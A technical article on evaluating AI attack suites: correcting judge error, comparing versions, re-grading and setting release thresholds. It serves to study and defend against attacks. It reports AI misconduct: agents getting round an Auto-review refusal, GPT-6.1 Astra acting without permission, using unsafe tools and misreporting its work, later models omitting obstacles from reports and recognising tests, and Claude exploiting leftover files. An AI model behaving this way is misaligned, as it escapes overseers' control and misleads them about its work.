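Multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision removes false alarms but can't restore the attacks the judge missed, because the reported ASR never included them. In Gao's data, the correction works well for HarmBench's classifier, which misses very few attacks. The corrected ASR is 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the true 45.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction lowers the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate. Gao recommends the correction but notes that it doesn't fix low sensitivity.

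A formula that uses both error rates can deal with missed attacks too:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The numerator takes the share of attacks that the judge labels successful and subtracts the share it would label successful if every attack failed. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the result to account for successful attacks that the judge missed.

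Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and the observed ASR is 3%. The estimate is

(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78 = 1.3%.

The judge flagged 30 of the suite's 1,000 attacks. The formula implies that about 20 of those flags were false alarms and 10 were correct, and that the judge missed two or three other attacks it should have flagged.

If the observed ASR is 1%, the estimate is −0.01 ÷ 0.78, or −1.3%, which is impossible. This judge should flag about 2% of responses even if no attack works, so either its specificity on this suite is higher than 0.98 or chance produced fewer false alarms than expected. In both cases, judge error is too large relative to the observed ASR for the estimate to be reliable, and reporting it as 0% would hide this.

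Even the 3% result is sensitive to the judge's specificity. If specificity is 0.97 instead of 0.98, the estimate falls to zero, and if it is 0.99, the estimate rises to 2.5%. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires human labels for about 750 failed attacks.

Most calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. People labelled 164 pairs of comments, and the judge, GPT-5.4, was right about 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Its specificity was therefore 96.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 91% to 99%. That may be precise enough for counting something common, but for an attack suite with an observed ASR of 3%, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate alone would be larger than the ASR.

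The formula also becomes unreliable as the judge gets closer to guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the denominator, called Youden's *J*, as a warning sign. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell success from failure. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of ten when *J* is 0.1.

### When the judge's errors differ between versions

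A developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every release only if the rates stay the same, which is one of the conditions Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing attack success rates. The error rates could change if, for example, a new version starts to comply after an opening refusal and the judge mislabels half of those responses.

| Version | True ASR | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed ASR | Estimate with the old error rates |
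|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2.5% | 80% | 98% | 3.95% | 2.5% |
| New | 5.0% | 40% | 98% | 3.90% | 2.4% |

The true attack success rate has doubled, but the corrected figure has fallen slightly. The formula gives the correct rate for the old version, and the developer cannot tell from these numbers that anything is wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case of the same failure in the grading of exam answers. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. When the study corrected both models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates, it confidently ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one. It recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking the difference before sharing a correction. This requires human labels for both models, so it cancels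 much of the labeling work that sharing would save.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling a sample by hand is the most reliable remedy, and it takes less work if the developer samples flagged and unflagged responses at different rates. In the running example, the judge flagged 18 of 940 responses. A person can read all 18 and remove the false alarms, so the developer does not need to estimate the judge's specificity.

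Checking the 922 responses recorded as resisted takes more labels than checking the 18 flagged as successful attacks. If a person reads 100 of the 922 at random and finds no missed attack, the true share of misses could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. That would add 27 successful attacks and raise the ASR to 4.8%, above the gate's 3% limit. If a person reads 300 and finds none, the share of misses could be at most 1%, or about nine attacks. The ASR would then be at most 2.9%, even if all 18 flagged attacks were real, and the release could pass the gate. Labeling these 300 responses and the 18 flagged ones takes 318 labels in total.

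That result covers the suite as a whole. If the 300 responses are split evenly across ten categories, each has only 30, and finding no misses in a category's 30 responses is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10%. Judges' errors vary so much by category that a developer should assign more of the labels to categories where the judge has a poor record or where a missed attack would do the most harm.

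Human labels also contain errors. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them, while Maiorano's two human evaluators showed only fair agreement with each other. Two people should independently label part of the sample so that the developer knows how often the criteria allow different labels.

A second automated judge costs less than human reviewers and is good at finding responses that need a closer look. If two judges disagree on 5% of the 940 responses, somebody has 47 to read. Agreement between judges is much less useful as evidence that the labels are right. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. They also isolated the responses that all or nearly all of the judges but one had mislabelled. The remaining judge did far worse on these than usual, with an accuracy as low as 17%, which would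 not happen if the judges erred independently.

Erez and colleagues combined three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4, by majority vote and got an accuracy of 88%, slightly below the 89% for Grok alone. The two weaker judges sometimes outvoted Grok.

Developers can also replace only some of the default judges. A full garak scan cost Erez and colleagues about $15, and using Grok to judge every category added $5.25. Replacing only the few default judges where a switch would help most raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added 15 cents. Replacing a further group raised accuracy to 88.6% and brought the added cost to $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 judges replaced, then fell because the remaining default judges were more accurate than Grok. Nearly half of the text Grok read came from one category with very long prompts, where it was only two points more accurate than the default judge.

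Those prices don't include the cost of finding out which judges to replace. Erez and colleagues also used the same responses to choose the replacements and to measure the gain, so a developer who copied their list might gain less on a new target. But the first step is so cheap that a team with rule-based judges has little reason to skip it.

Some faults in a judge can be found without human labels. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool from the research organisation RAND, rewrites responses and checks that the judge's score stays the same when the meaning is kept and changes appropriately when the meaning changes. In early tests of four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable on all four, and changes in formatting, wording or length were enough to cause failures. A judge can pass such tests and still apply the wrong definition of success, so the tests are best used to rule out judges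 before human labelling begins.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest two further remedies. One is to count a request as broken only if the judge flags several responses to it. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance that the target really complied at least once rises from 22% with one flag to 70% with five. However, repeated flags on one request probably share a cause, so the real gain is smaller, and a request that the target complied with only once could be missed.

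The other option is to drop requests that are hard for the judges to score. Keeping the 41 most consistent of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. This is a poor choice for a release gate because the judges would still be wrong about three in ten of the suspicious responses, and the suite would lose 59 requests for being hard to score, whether or not they were dangerous. A developer would do better to keep those requests and have people label the results.

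## Comparing pass rates across versions

When an attack suite's pass rate falls from 97.0% to 96.5%, the new version of the target may be easier to attack, or it may just have had an unlucky run. The developer may also have added harder attacks, replaced the judge or given each attack more time. The two percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, so the developer needs a record of how its team produced the earlier pass rate.

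### What a baseline record should hold

| What to record | Change that can imitate a regression | Change that can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Target version, with its prompts, filters and settings | The team tests the new version without the filter that protected the old one | The team tests the new version with a filter that the product won't have |
| Suite version | The team adds harder attacks | The team drops attacks that used to work |
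| Judge version and instructions | The new judge catches successes that the old one missed | The new judge misses successes that the old one caught |
| Harness settings, such as time limits | A longer limit lets more attacks finish | A shorter limit cuts attacks off |
| Attempts at each case | The attacker gets ten attempts where it used to get one | The attacker gets one attempt where it used to get ten |
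| Errors and unscored cases | Crashes remove easy cases | Crashes remove the cases that the new version would fail |

The record also needs the result of every case, so that evaluators can see which cases changed, and a full log of what the target did, so that they can apply a new judge to the old version's behaviour.

OpenAI notes that the older models' scores in the GPT-6 Astra system card may come from later versions of those models than the ones tested at launch. A score can therefore change while the model's name stays the same, which complicates even the first row.

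Which version scores higher can depend on the budget for each test case. On ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-6 Sol wrote working exploits for 22.1% of the challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 30.3%. But the older model produced far more text, and GPT-6 Sol did better when both produced about the same amount. A record that gives only the best score would omit the reason for the difference.

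Gates that limit cost need the same care. Liu found that the HAL leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. The double counting depended on the agent program and the model's provider. A developer who switched providers could therefore see reported costs double or halve when spending hadn't changed.

### Re-grading old runs with a new judge

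When a developer improves a judge, the old scores stop being comparable with the new ones. The developer can often fix this by re-grading the old version's saved runs with the new judge.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| New version | Not scored | 96.0% |

The team would normally have two scores, 97.0% for the old version and 96.0% for the new one, an apparent drop of one point. When the new judge grades both versions, the new one scores 0.8 points higher.

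Re-grading can go wrong too. Liu re-graded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, using four builds of its grading software.

| Domain | What changed | Effect on scores | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Fixes to the grading code | 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions reversed | A warning that old and new scores weren't comparable |
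| Airline | Success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results flipped, and models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points | A list of the fixes, without that warning |
| Telecom | The software misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | A warning for each failed call, then an ordinary-looking score |

The banking fixes were correct and well documented, but they moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the airline domain, some results changed from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so the averages understated the change. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also swapped places. A team that re-graded one version's runs but not the other's would be comparing results from two different tests.

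The telecom fault occurred because the re-grading software failed to recognise τ²-bench's solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The software identified this mode by looking for a particular agent name, but the four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. It therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed call to them failed. The software continued grading despite these failures, and one score fell from 99% to 17%. A release gate would have blocked a good agent as a result, and in an attack suite the missing tools could have made successful attacks look as if they had failed.

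Liu recommends that re-grading software stop when too many replayed calls return something different from the original, and that it list every result that changed. Another easy safeguard is to re-grade the old runs with the old judge first. If that doesn't reproduce the old scores, the developer has a replay problem to fix before trying the new judge.

Saved logs can also contain actions that the agent never took. In 68% of 2,334 public airline records on HAL, Liu found actions that the grader had added while replaying the reference solution. In 58 records, the agent hadn't used any tools, but the log contained the entire correct sequence. Among records whose reference solution had at least two actions (not counting ones that end the conversation), replaying the unchanged log reproduced the recorded score 70% of the time. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%. A baseline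 log should therefore identify who took each action.

### How much one version differs from itself

Even with all these settings fixed, results will differ from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, using three models and two agent programs. Scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. If a gate compares one run of each version on a benchmark like this, a one-point drop is very weak evidence of a regression.

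Scores on individual tasks can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 even though the environment started in the same state each time.

A stable total can also hide many changes in which tasks pass. *SWE-agent* (2024) gives results for six runs of a coding agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. The agent solved between 52 and 56 of 300 tasks in each run, but it solved 98 different tasks across the six runs. The published rates imply that the results of two runs differed on about 36 tasks on average, so a developer comparing them would have found about 18 new failures and 18 new passes with no change to the agent. More recent work on coding agents, which Liu cites, found that switching harnesses changed the results of as many tasks as rerunning the same setup did.

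### Thirty new failures and 25 new passes

Suppose the old version passes 970 of 1,000 attack cases and the new version passes 965 of the same 1,000. This table matches the results case by case.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 965 | 35 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, ignores the 945 cases in which both versions got the same result. It asks whether the other 55 split more unevenly than coin tosses would:

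(new failures − new passes)² ÷ (new failures + new passes) = (30 − 25)² ÷ 55 = 25/55 = 0.45.

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to indicate a change in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Chance alone produces a split at least this uneven about half the time, so the total shows no clear change. The versions may still differ in safety, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of nearly 2 points to a gain of nearly 1.

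In the table, only five of the old version's 30 failures recurred in the new version. Either the team fixed most of those weaknesses while introducing a similar number of new ones, or many of the results vary by chance. Running the old version a second time would help show which. If its two runs also disagree on about 55 cases, the number of changes between versions is normal for repeated runs of the same version.

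But the developer still has to look at which cases changed. For example, all 30 new failures could be among 50 attempts to steal passwords, all of which the old version resisted.

| Category | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Password theft (50 cases) | 50 passes (100%) | 20 passes (40%) |
| Everything else (950 cases) | 920 passes (96.8%) | 945 passes (99.5%) |
| Whole suite | 970 passes (97.0%) | 965 passes (96.5%) |

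If each change were equally likely to be a failure or a pass, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about one in a billion. The new version is clearly much worse at protecting passwords, but the improvement elsewhere almost cancels this out in the total.

Smaller clusters are harder to interpret. If a suite has ten categories with five changed results each, there is a 27% chance that all five changes in at least one category are new failures, even if the new version is no worse. The developer should decide which categories are severe before seeing the results, and rerun the cases in any category that looks worse.

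Both versions should get the same number of runs on the same cases. If a team reruns only the 30 new failures because those might block the release, the comparison will favor the new version. Suppose chance decides each of those cases, so that half of them pass on the second try. Accepting the second result would raise the new version's total from 965 to 980 and turn a five-case drop into a ten-case improvement.

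A person should also read the new failures, because a more capable version may fail a case for a good reason. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the test's designers had expected. Similarly, the judge in an attack case might mistake a new way of warning the user for compliance.

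### A frozen core and a supply of new attacks

A test suite that never changes makes pass rates easy to compare, but its attacks become outdated. Changing the suite with every release keeps the attacks current but makes pass rates harder to compare. If the developer replaces 200 easy cases that the target always passes with 200 new attacks that it resists 90% of the time, the number of passes falls from 970 to 950 even though the target hasn't changed.

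One solution is to split the suite. In a suite of 1,000 cases, for example, 700 could stay the same from release to release, and the developer would use only their results for the long-term comparison. The other 300 would be new attacks, which the developer replaces regularly and runs on both the old and the new version. Comparing results from the two parts can also show whether an improvement extends beyond the familiar cases.

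| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen core | 96% | 99% | +3 points |
| New attacks | 90% | 90% | None |

In this example, the new version has improved only on attacks that the developer already knew about. The developer may have trained it on the core cases or similar ones. The developer may also have fixed some real weaknesses that the new attacks don't test, and would need to compare the two sets before deciding.

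Models can score much lower on new test cases than on old ones, as OpenAI's cyber tests show. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but at most 5.5% on an internal version with recently disclosed ones. GPT-6 Luna scored 43.4% on the first and zero on the second. OpenAI suspects that the models saw some of the older flaws in training. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer with only the older test would overestimate how well these models exploit newly disclosed flaws.

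The cleanest way to compare two versions is to alternate between them on the same day, with the same judge, harness and limits, so that an outage or a slow server is likely to affect both. This takes twice as many runs as reusing the old results and works only while the old version is available, which is a good reason to keep a copy.

Side-by-side runs still need separate environments. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier trials. If the old version always runs first in a shared folder, the new version could find the old one's work there and appear to have improved.

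### A baseline that moves with every release

A gate that allows a drop of one point from the previous release can allow a drop of ten points over ten releases. A target that starts at a 98% pass rate could pass the gate at every release and still end at 88%, with its attack success rate rising from 2% to 12%.

A developer can catch a slow decline in pass rates by choosing one release as a fixed baseline and limiting the total drop from it, in addition to the drop from the previous release. The comparison with the previous release helps engineers find the change that caused a problem. A minimum pass rate would also stop the decline eventually, but a pass rate that starts far above the minimum could fall a long way first.

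Another option is to use the best result so far as the baseline, but that result tends to overstate the true pass rate because it is partly luck. For a target with a true pass rate of 97% and 1,000 independent cases, the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.54 points. The best of ten such results will be about 0.8 points too high on average, so an eleventh version that is just as good will usually look worse. A fixed baseline should come from several runs of one chosen release.

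A fixed baseline also needs maintenance. The developer has to re-grade the reference release's saved runs when the judge changes, and run the reference release on the new attacks when the attacks change. Otherwise a difference in pass rates could come from the new judge or attacks rather than from the new release.

### What to do with a saturated suite

A suite is saturated when the target passes nearly everything it can pass. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. That gain is under four points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell about 18-fold. The next version can gain at most 0.21 points, however much better it is.

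Pass rates can mislead people about a new model if the tests don't cover the tasks on which it improved. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo tested only single-attempt coding, which missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new test.

Anthropic recommends that when a capability suite reaches a high pass rate, its tasks "graduate" into a regression suite that the team runs continuously. The video-editing company Descript, for instance, runs separate suites for quality and regressions. Similarly, once a later version resists an attack that used to succeed, the team can keep running that attack to check that the weakness hasn't come back. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods for this purpose.

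Saturated suites are good at detecting drops because their results vary little. With 1,000 independent cases, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.3 points at 99%. A two-point drop that would be easy to miss at 50% is therefore hard to miss at 99%. However, a target can still resist every old attack while becoming weaker against new ones.

A single pass isn't enough to move a case from the capability suite to the regression suite. Suppose a team moves 100 cases after one pass each, but the target's true pass rate on all of them is 90%. About ten will fail in the next run and look like regressions. Requiring five passes in a row would still let 59% of such cases through, so borderline cases need more than five repeats. A case that never becomes reliable can stay in the capability suite.

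Removing saturated cases altogether makes differences between models easier to see, but it also lowers the scores. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI filtered a set of jailbreak tests based on StrongREJECT, removing the examples that all its models, even the old GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. If a model passes 980 of 1,000 cases and the developer removes 800 that every model passes, its score falls from 98% to 90% (180 of 200). Anyone comparing the two scores could mistake the drop for a regression. The developer would also not notice if a later version failed one of the 800 removed cases. Moving those cases to a regression suite avoids both problems, provided that the developer reports the two suites' scores separately.

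### How OpenAI's system cards compare versions

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, judges and datasets change. Instead, the card gives new results for older models beside Astra's. This is the right approach, although outsiders depend on OpenAI to choose which older models to include.

The card also shows how much a baseline can change. One test measures how often an agent tries to get round a refusal by Auto-review, a system in which a second model can block the agent's commands. In the card's original results from September 3, 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. On September 22, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna using a slightly updated test, on which the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.3%.

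OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the new test from ordinary variation between runs, so the cause of the increase is unclear. The figures in the new table are still comparable with each other, because OpenAI ran the older models on the updated test too. On that test, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna tried to get round refusals in 4.3% of runs, 3 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Luna's new figure with Sol's original one would show a gap of only 0.7 points.

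The card's change log lists the main edits, including the updated alignment tests. OpenAI also removed a plot comparing how often models reason about being graded, because it had caused confusion. A list of the results that flipped, like the one Liu recommends for re-grading, would also show readers how much these changes mattered.

OpenAI also discloses some regressions in models it released. In tests with cybersecurity requests from real chats, the share of safe responses fell from 98.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.7% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI calls this modest, which is true in percentage points, but the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.7% to 4.3%, or about two and a half times the earlier rate. The table includes neither the number of cases nor a confidence interval, so readers can't tell how much of the increase could be due to chance, though the card does include intervals for its fixed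 set of jailbreaks.

The best comparison in the card replays the same tasks with two versions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol 50,319 coding tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and compared the results with GPT-5.6 Sol's. It flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 42 tasks for the new model and 66 for the old one. The McNemar statistic is at least (66 − 42)² ÷ (66 + 42) = 5.3, however many tasks were flagged for both models. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the tasks are independent, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, even though such behaviour occurred in only about one task in a thousand.

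A new version can also appear better because it recognises the test more often. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs of this in 4.76% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either of these models or Astra had shown such signs, the reduction in serious flags barely changed, from 36% to 37%. This is reassuring, but the check would miss a model that recognised a test without showing signs of it in its written reasoning.

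### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, partly because of a comparison between versions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

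Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's original report, reports that in tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. Rai reported that it showed more of this deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

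The model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An agent that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle will complete more tasks, but some obstacles are there to stop it. If OpenAI had averaged the two kinds of test into one pass rate, the gain in persistence could have hidden the decline in staying within scope.

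The week before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions (Associated Press, 2026). According to Mint, OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't the model in the incident behind the pause. The other incidents may still have given the test results more weight in the decision, but the public accounts don't show whether they did.

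They also give no threshold, pass rate or number of cases for either behaviour. Outsiders therefore know the direction of the regression but can't tell whether the model missed a limit set in advance or people judged the results case by case. The recent updates listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main comparisons in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests.

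GPT-6 Astra was a sensible baseline because customers were already using it. If OpenAI had compared GPT-6.2 only with the withheld GPT-6.1, the new model could have looked like an improvement even if it was worse than the one in use. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That could be right, but it depends on how much the models' behaviour changes when they recognise a test, and the scores alone don't measure that.

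OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it left obstacles out of reports, a fault similar to one of the two for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder or less frequent in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have had better safeguards by then. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

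## Setting the thresholds

A developer can hold two versions to the same standard only if someone writes the standard down before testing either one. A single pass mark isn't enough, because the hypothetical developer's version cleared the 97% threshold with 60 results missing, 40 of them from a single category of 50 attacks. A gate for that suite needs four separate limits.

| Limit | What it guards against |
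|---|---|
| Highest acceptable failure rate | A target that too many attacks get through |
| Lowest coverage per category | A category in which too few cases produced a score |
| Highest harness error rate | A pass that could become a fail if the missing results came in |
| Largest permitted drop from baseline | A version that clears the pass mark but is clearly worse than the old one |

When a version exceeds the limit on failure rate or the permitted drop, engineers have to work on the target. When coverage is too low or the error rate is too high, they have to repair the test and run it again. A single combined score would not show which of the two they need to fix.

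### Limits from past results and from tolerable harm

The easiest way to choose a threshold is to look at earlier results. If ten runs of the version in use average 98%, with a standard deviation of half a point, then a threshold of 97% is two standard deviations below the average, and an unchanged version will fall below it about 2% of the time. Maiorano set several thresholds from trial runs. This method detects changes well, but if the earlier versions were unsafe, new versions that are just as unsafe will pass.

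A threshold on the average score can also miss what matters to users. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, describes tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failures, improved only marginally. A team that kept raising its accuracy threshold over that period could have ended up with an agent that was hardly more reliable.

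A developer can instead start from the harm it is willing to tolerate and work backwards. Suppose the email assistant's users receive 2,000 malicious messages a month in total, and the developer decides it can accept at most one stolen mailbox a year. The limit is then one successful attack in 24,000, or about 0.004%. There is a reason for this limit, but a 1,000-case suite is far too small to check it.

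### Pricing a wrong release and a wrong delay

Another method compares the cost of releasing a weak version with the cost of waiting. Suppose a month's delay costs $30,000 in lost sales and staff time, and that waiting lets engineers fix the weakness. If a share *r* of the month's 2,000 attacks would succeed and each success costs *H* dollars, releasing now costs 2,000 × *r* × *H*. Release is the cheaper choice as long as

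r < 30,000 ÷ (2,000 × H).

| Cost of one successful attack | Highest attack success rate at which release is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $500 | 3% |
| $1,500 | 1% |
| $15,000 | 0.1% |
| $150,000 | 0.01% |

The example's 97% threshold is therefore about right if a successful attack costs $500. If it costs $15,000, the threshold should be 99.9%.

The table assumes that nobody uses the assistant during the delay. If customers keep using an older version that lets through 0.5% of attacks, waiting avoids only the extra failures the new version would add, so every limit rises by 0.5 percentage points. At $500 the limit becomes 3.5%, and at $15,000 it becomes 0.6%. When failures are expensive, the limit therefore allows the new version to be only slightly worse than the old one.

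The method's weak point is *H*, because the developer pays for the delay but the stolen messages belong to its users. A developer that counted only a $50 refund for each stolen message would get a limit of 30%.

Costs also affect how much doubt the developer can accept. If releasing a bad version would cost $570,000 and delaying a sound one $30,000, release is cheaper only when the probability that the version is bad is below 30,000 ÷ (30,000 + 570,000), or 5%. A test at the 95% confidence level may not meet this limit, because the probability that a passing version is bad also depends on how many candidates are bad. If a gate passes 5% of bad versions and 90% of sound ones, and one candidate in five is bad, 1.4% of the versions that pass are bad. If half the candidates are bad, the figure is 5.3%, which is above the limit.

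### What a run without failures supports

Few developers would want to put a number on the harm from the worst outcomes, but they can instead set a rule that a single success in a severe category blocks the release. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* supports treating severity separately because rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent harmless ones. It cites aviation, where a system's required reliability depends on the consequences of its failure.

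Each failure needs a severity rating, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't provide. The Princeton team had a language model check agents' records against fixed constraints, quote the evidence and rate the severity of each violation. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

A rule of "no successes" means little without a minimum number of cases. As in the coverage calculation, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *r* is the attack success rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%:

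(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no successes |
|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If the results include one success, the developer needs substantially more cases, 473 in total, to support a rate below 1%.

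The rule is also harder to satisfy when there are more cases. A version with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of producing no successes in 299 cases, but only a 5% chance in 2,995. A team therefore makes its own gate stricter by conscientiously adding severe cases, and can loosen it by cutting some when in a hurry. The specification should fix the number of cases as well as the rule.

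Testing the limit of one stolen mailbox a year would take about 72,000 test cases with no failures. A developer could make the limit practical to test by adding a second defence, such as asking the user to approve every message to a new address. If approval stops 99% of the attacks that get past the assistant, the assistant's own limit rises to about 0.4%, which takes around 720 cases with no failures to test. The 99% figure also needs testing, because users get used to clicking "approve".

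All these figures assume that attacks are drawn at random from the same population as the suite, but real attackers choose theirs. Suppose one possible prompt in 2,000 works. A suite of 299 random prompts has an 86% chance of containing none that work. An attacker who tries 10,000 prompts has a 99.3% chance of finding one that does, and can then send it to every user. The success rate measured by the suite would be near zero, while the rate in use could be near 100% until somebody fixed the flaw.

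To measure the risk from adaptive attackers more directly, a developer can treat each attacker as one case. If 20 skilled testers each spend a week trying to break the assistant and all fail, the formula gives an upper limit of 14% on the share of such testers who would succeed. That limit is much higher than the "below 1%" from 299 fixed prompts, but it applies to people who adapt their attacks, which the fixed prompts don't test.

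### How many results can go missing

The limit on harness errors follows from the pass mark. Let *p* be the pass rate among scored cases, *e* the share of planned cases with no score and *t* the threshold. In the worst case every missing result is a failure, so the pass rate over the whole plan is *p*(1 − *e*). The version still passes if

p(1 − e) ≥ t, which means e ≤ 1 − t/p.

In the example, *t* is 97% and *p* is 98.1%, so the error rate can be at most 1.1%, or 11 cases out of 1,000. The actual rate was 6%.

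| Pass rate among scored cases | Highest error rate at a 97% threshold |
|---|---|
| 97.0% | 0% |
| 98.1% | 1.1% |
| 99.5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 3.0% |

The limit depends on the pass rate, so the developer should commit in advance to the formula rather than a number. A fixed cap is still useful for detecting a broken harness. UK AISI suggests a team might tolerate some errors during development but none in production runs. The 10% tolerance in its sample code would be far too loose for this gate.

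The team also has to state how each suite counts missing cases. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that tasks within one benchmark can differ in what they count in the denominator, and recommends a separate record for each task. If an attack suite excludes crashed cases and a task suite counts them as failures, a 97% pass threshold is stricter for the task suite.

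Each category also needs its own limit, since all 11 permitted errors could fall among the 50 multi-turn attacks. The developer should base that limit on the size of weakness it wants to find. With 45 scored cases, the suite has a 90% chance of exposing a weakness that 5% of the prompts trigger, but with the ten multi-turn cases that ran, the chance is 40%.

### How far a new version may fall

The permitted drop should be larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same version. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, found that an average of 2.78% of labels differed between unchanged runs. If an attack suite varied as much, about 28 of 1,000 results would change between identical runs. If each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the standard deviation of the net change is √28, or about 5 cases. An unchanged version would then appear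 to drop by more than one percentage point (10 cases) about 3% of the time, so one point is a reasonable limit for this suite. A developer should measure the variation on its own suite, because the labels in that study didn't come from attacks.

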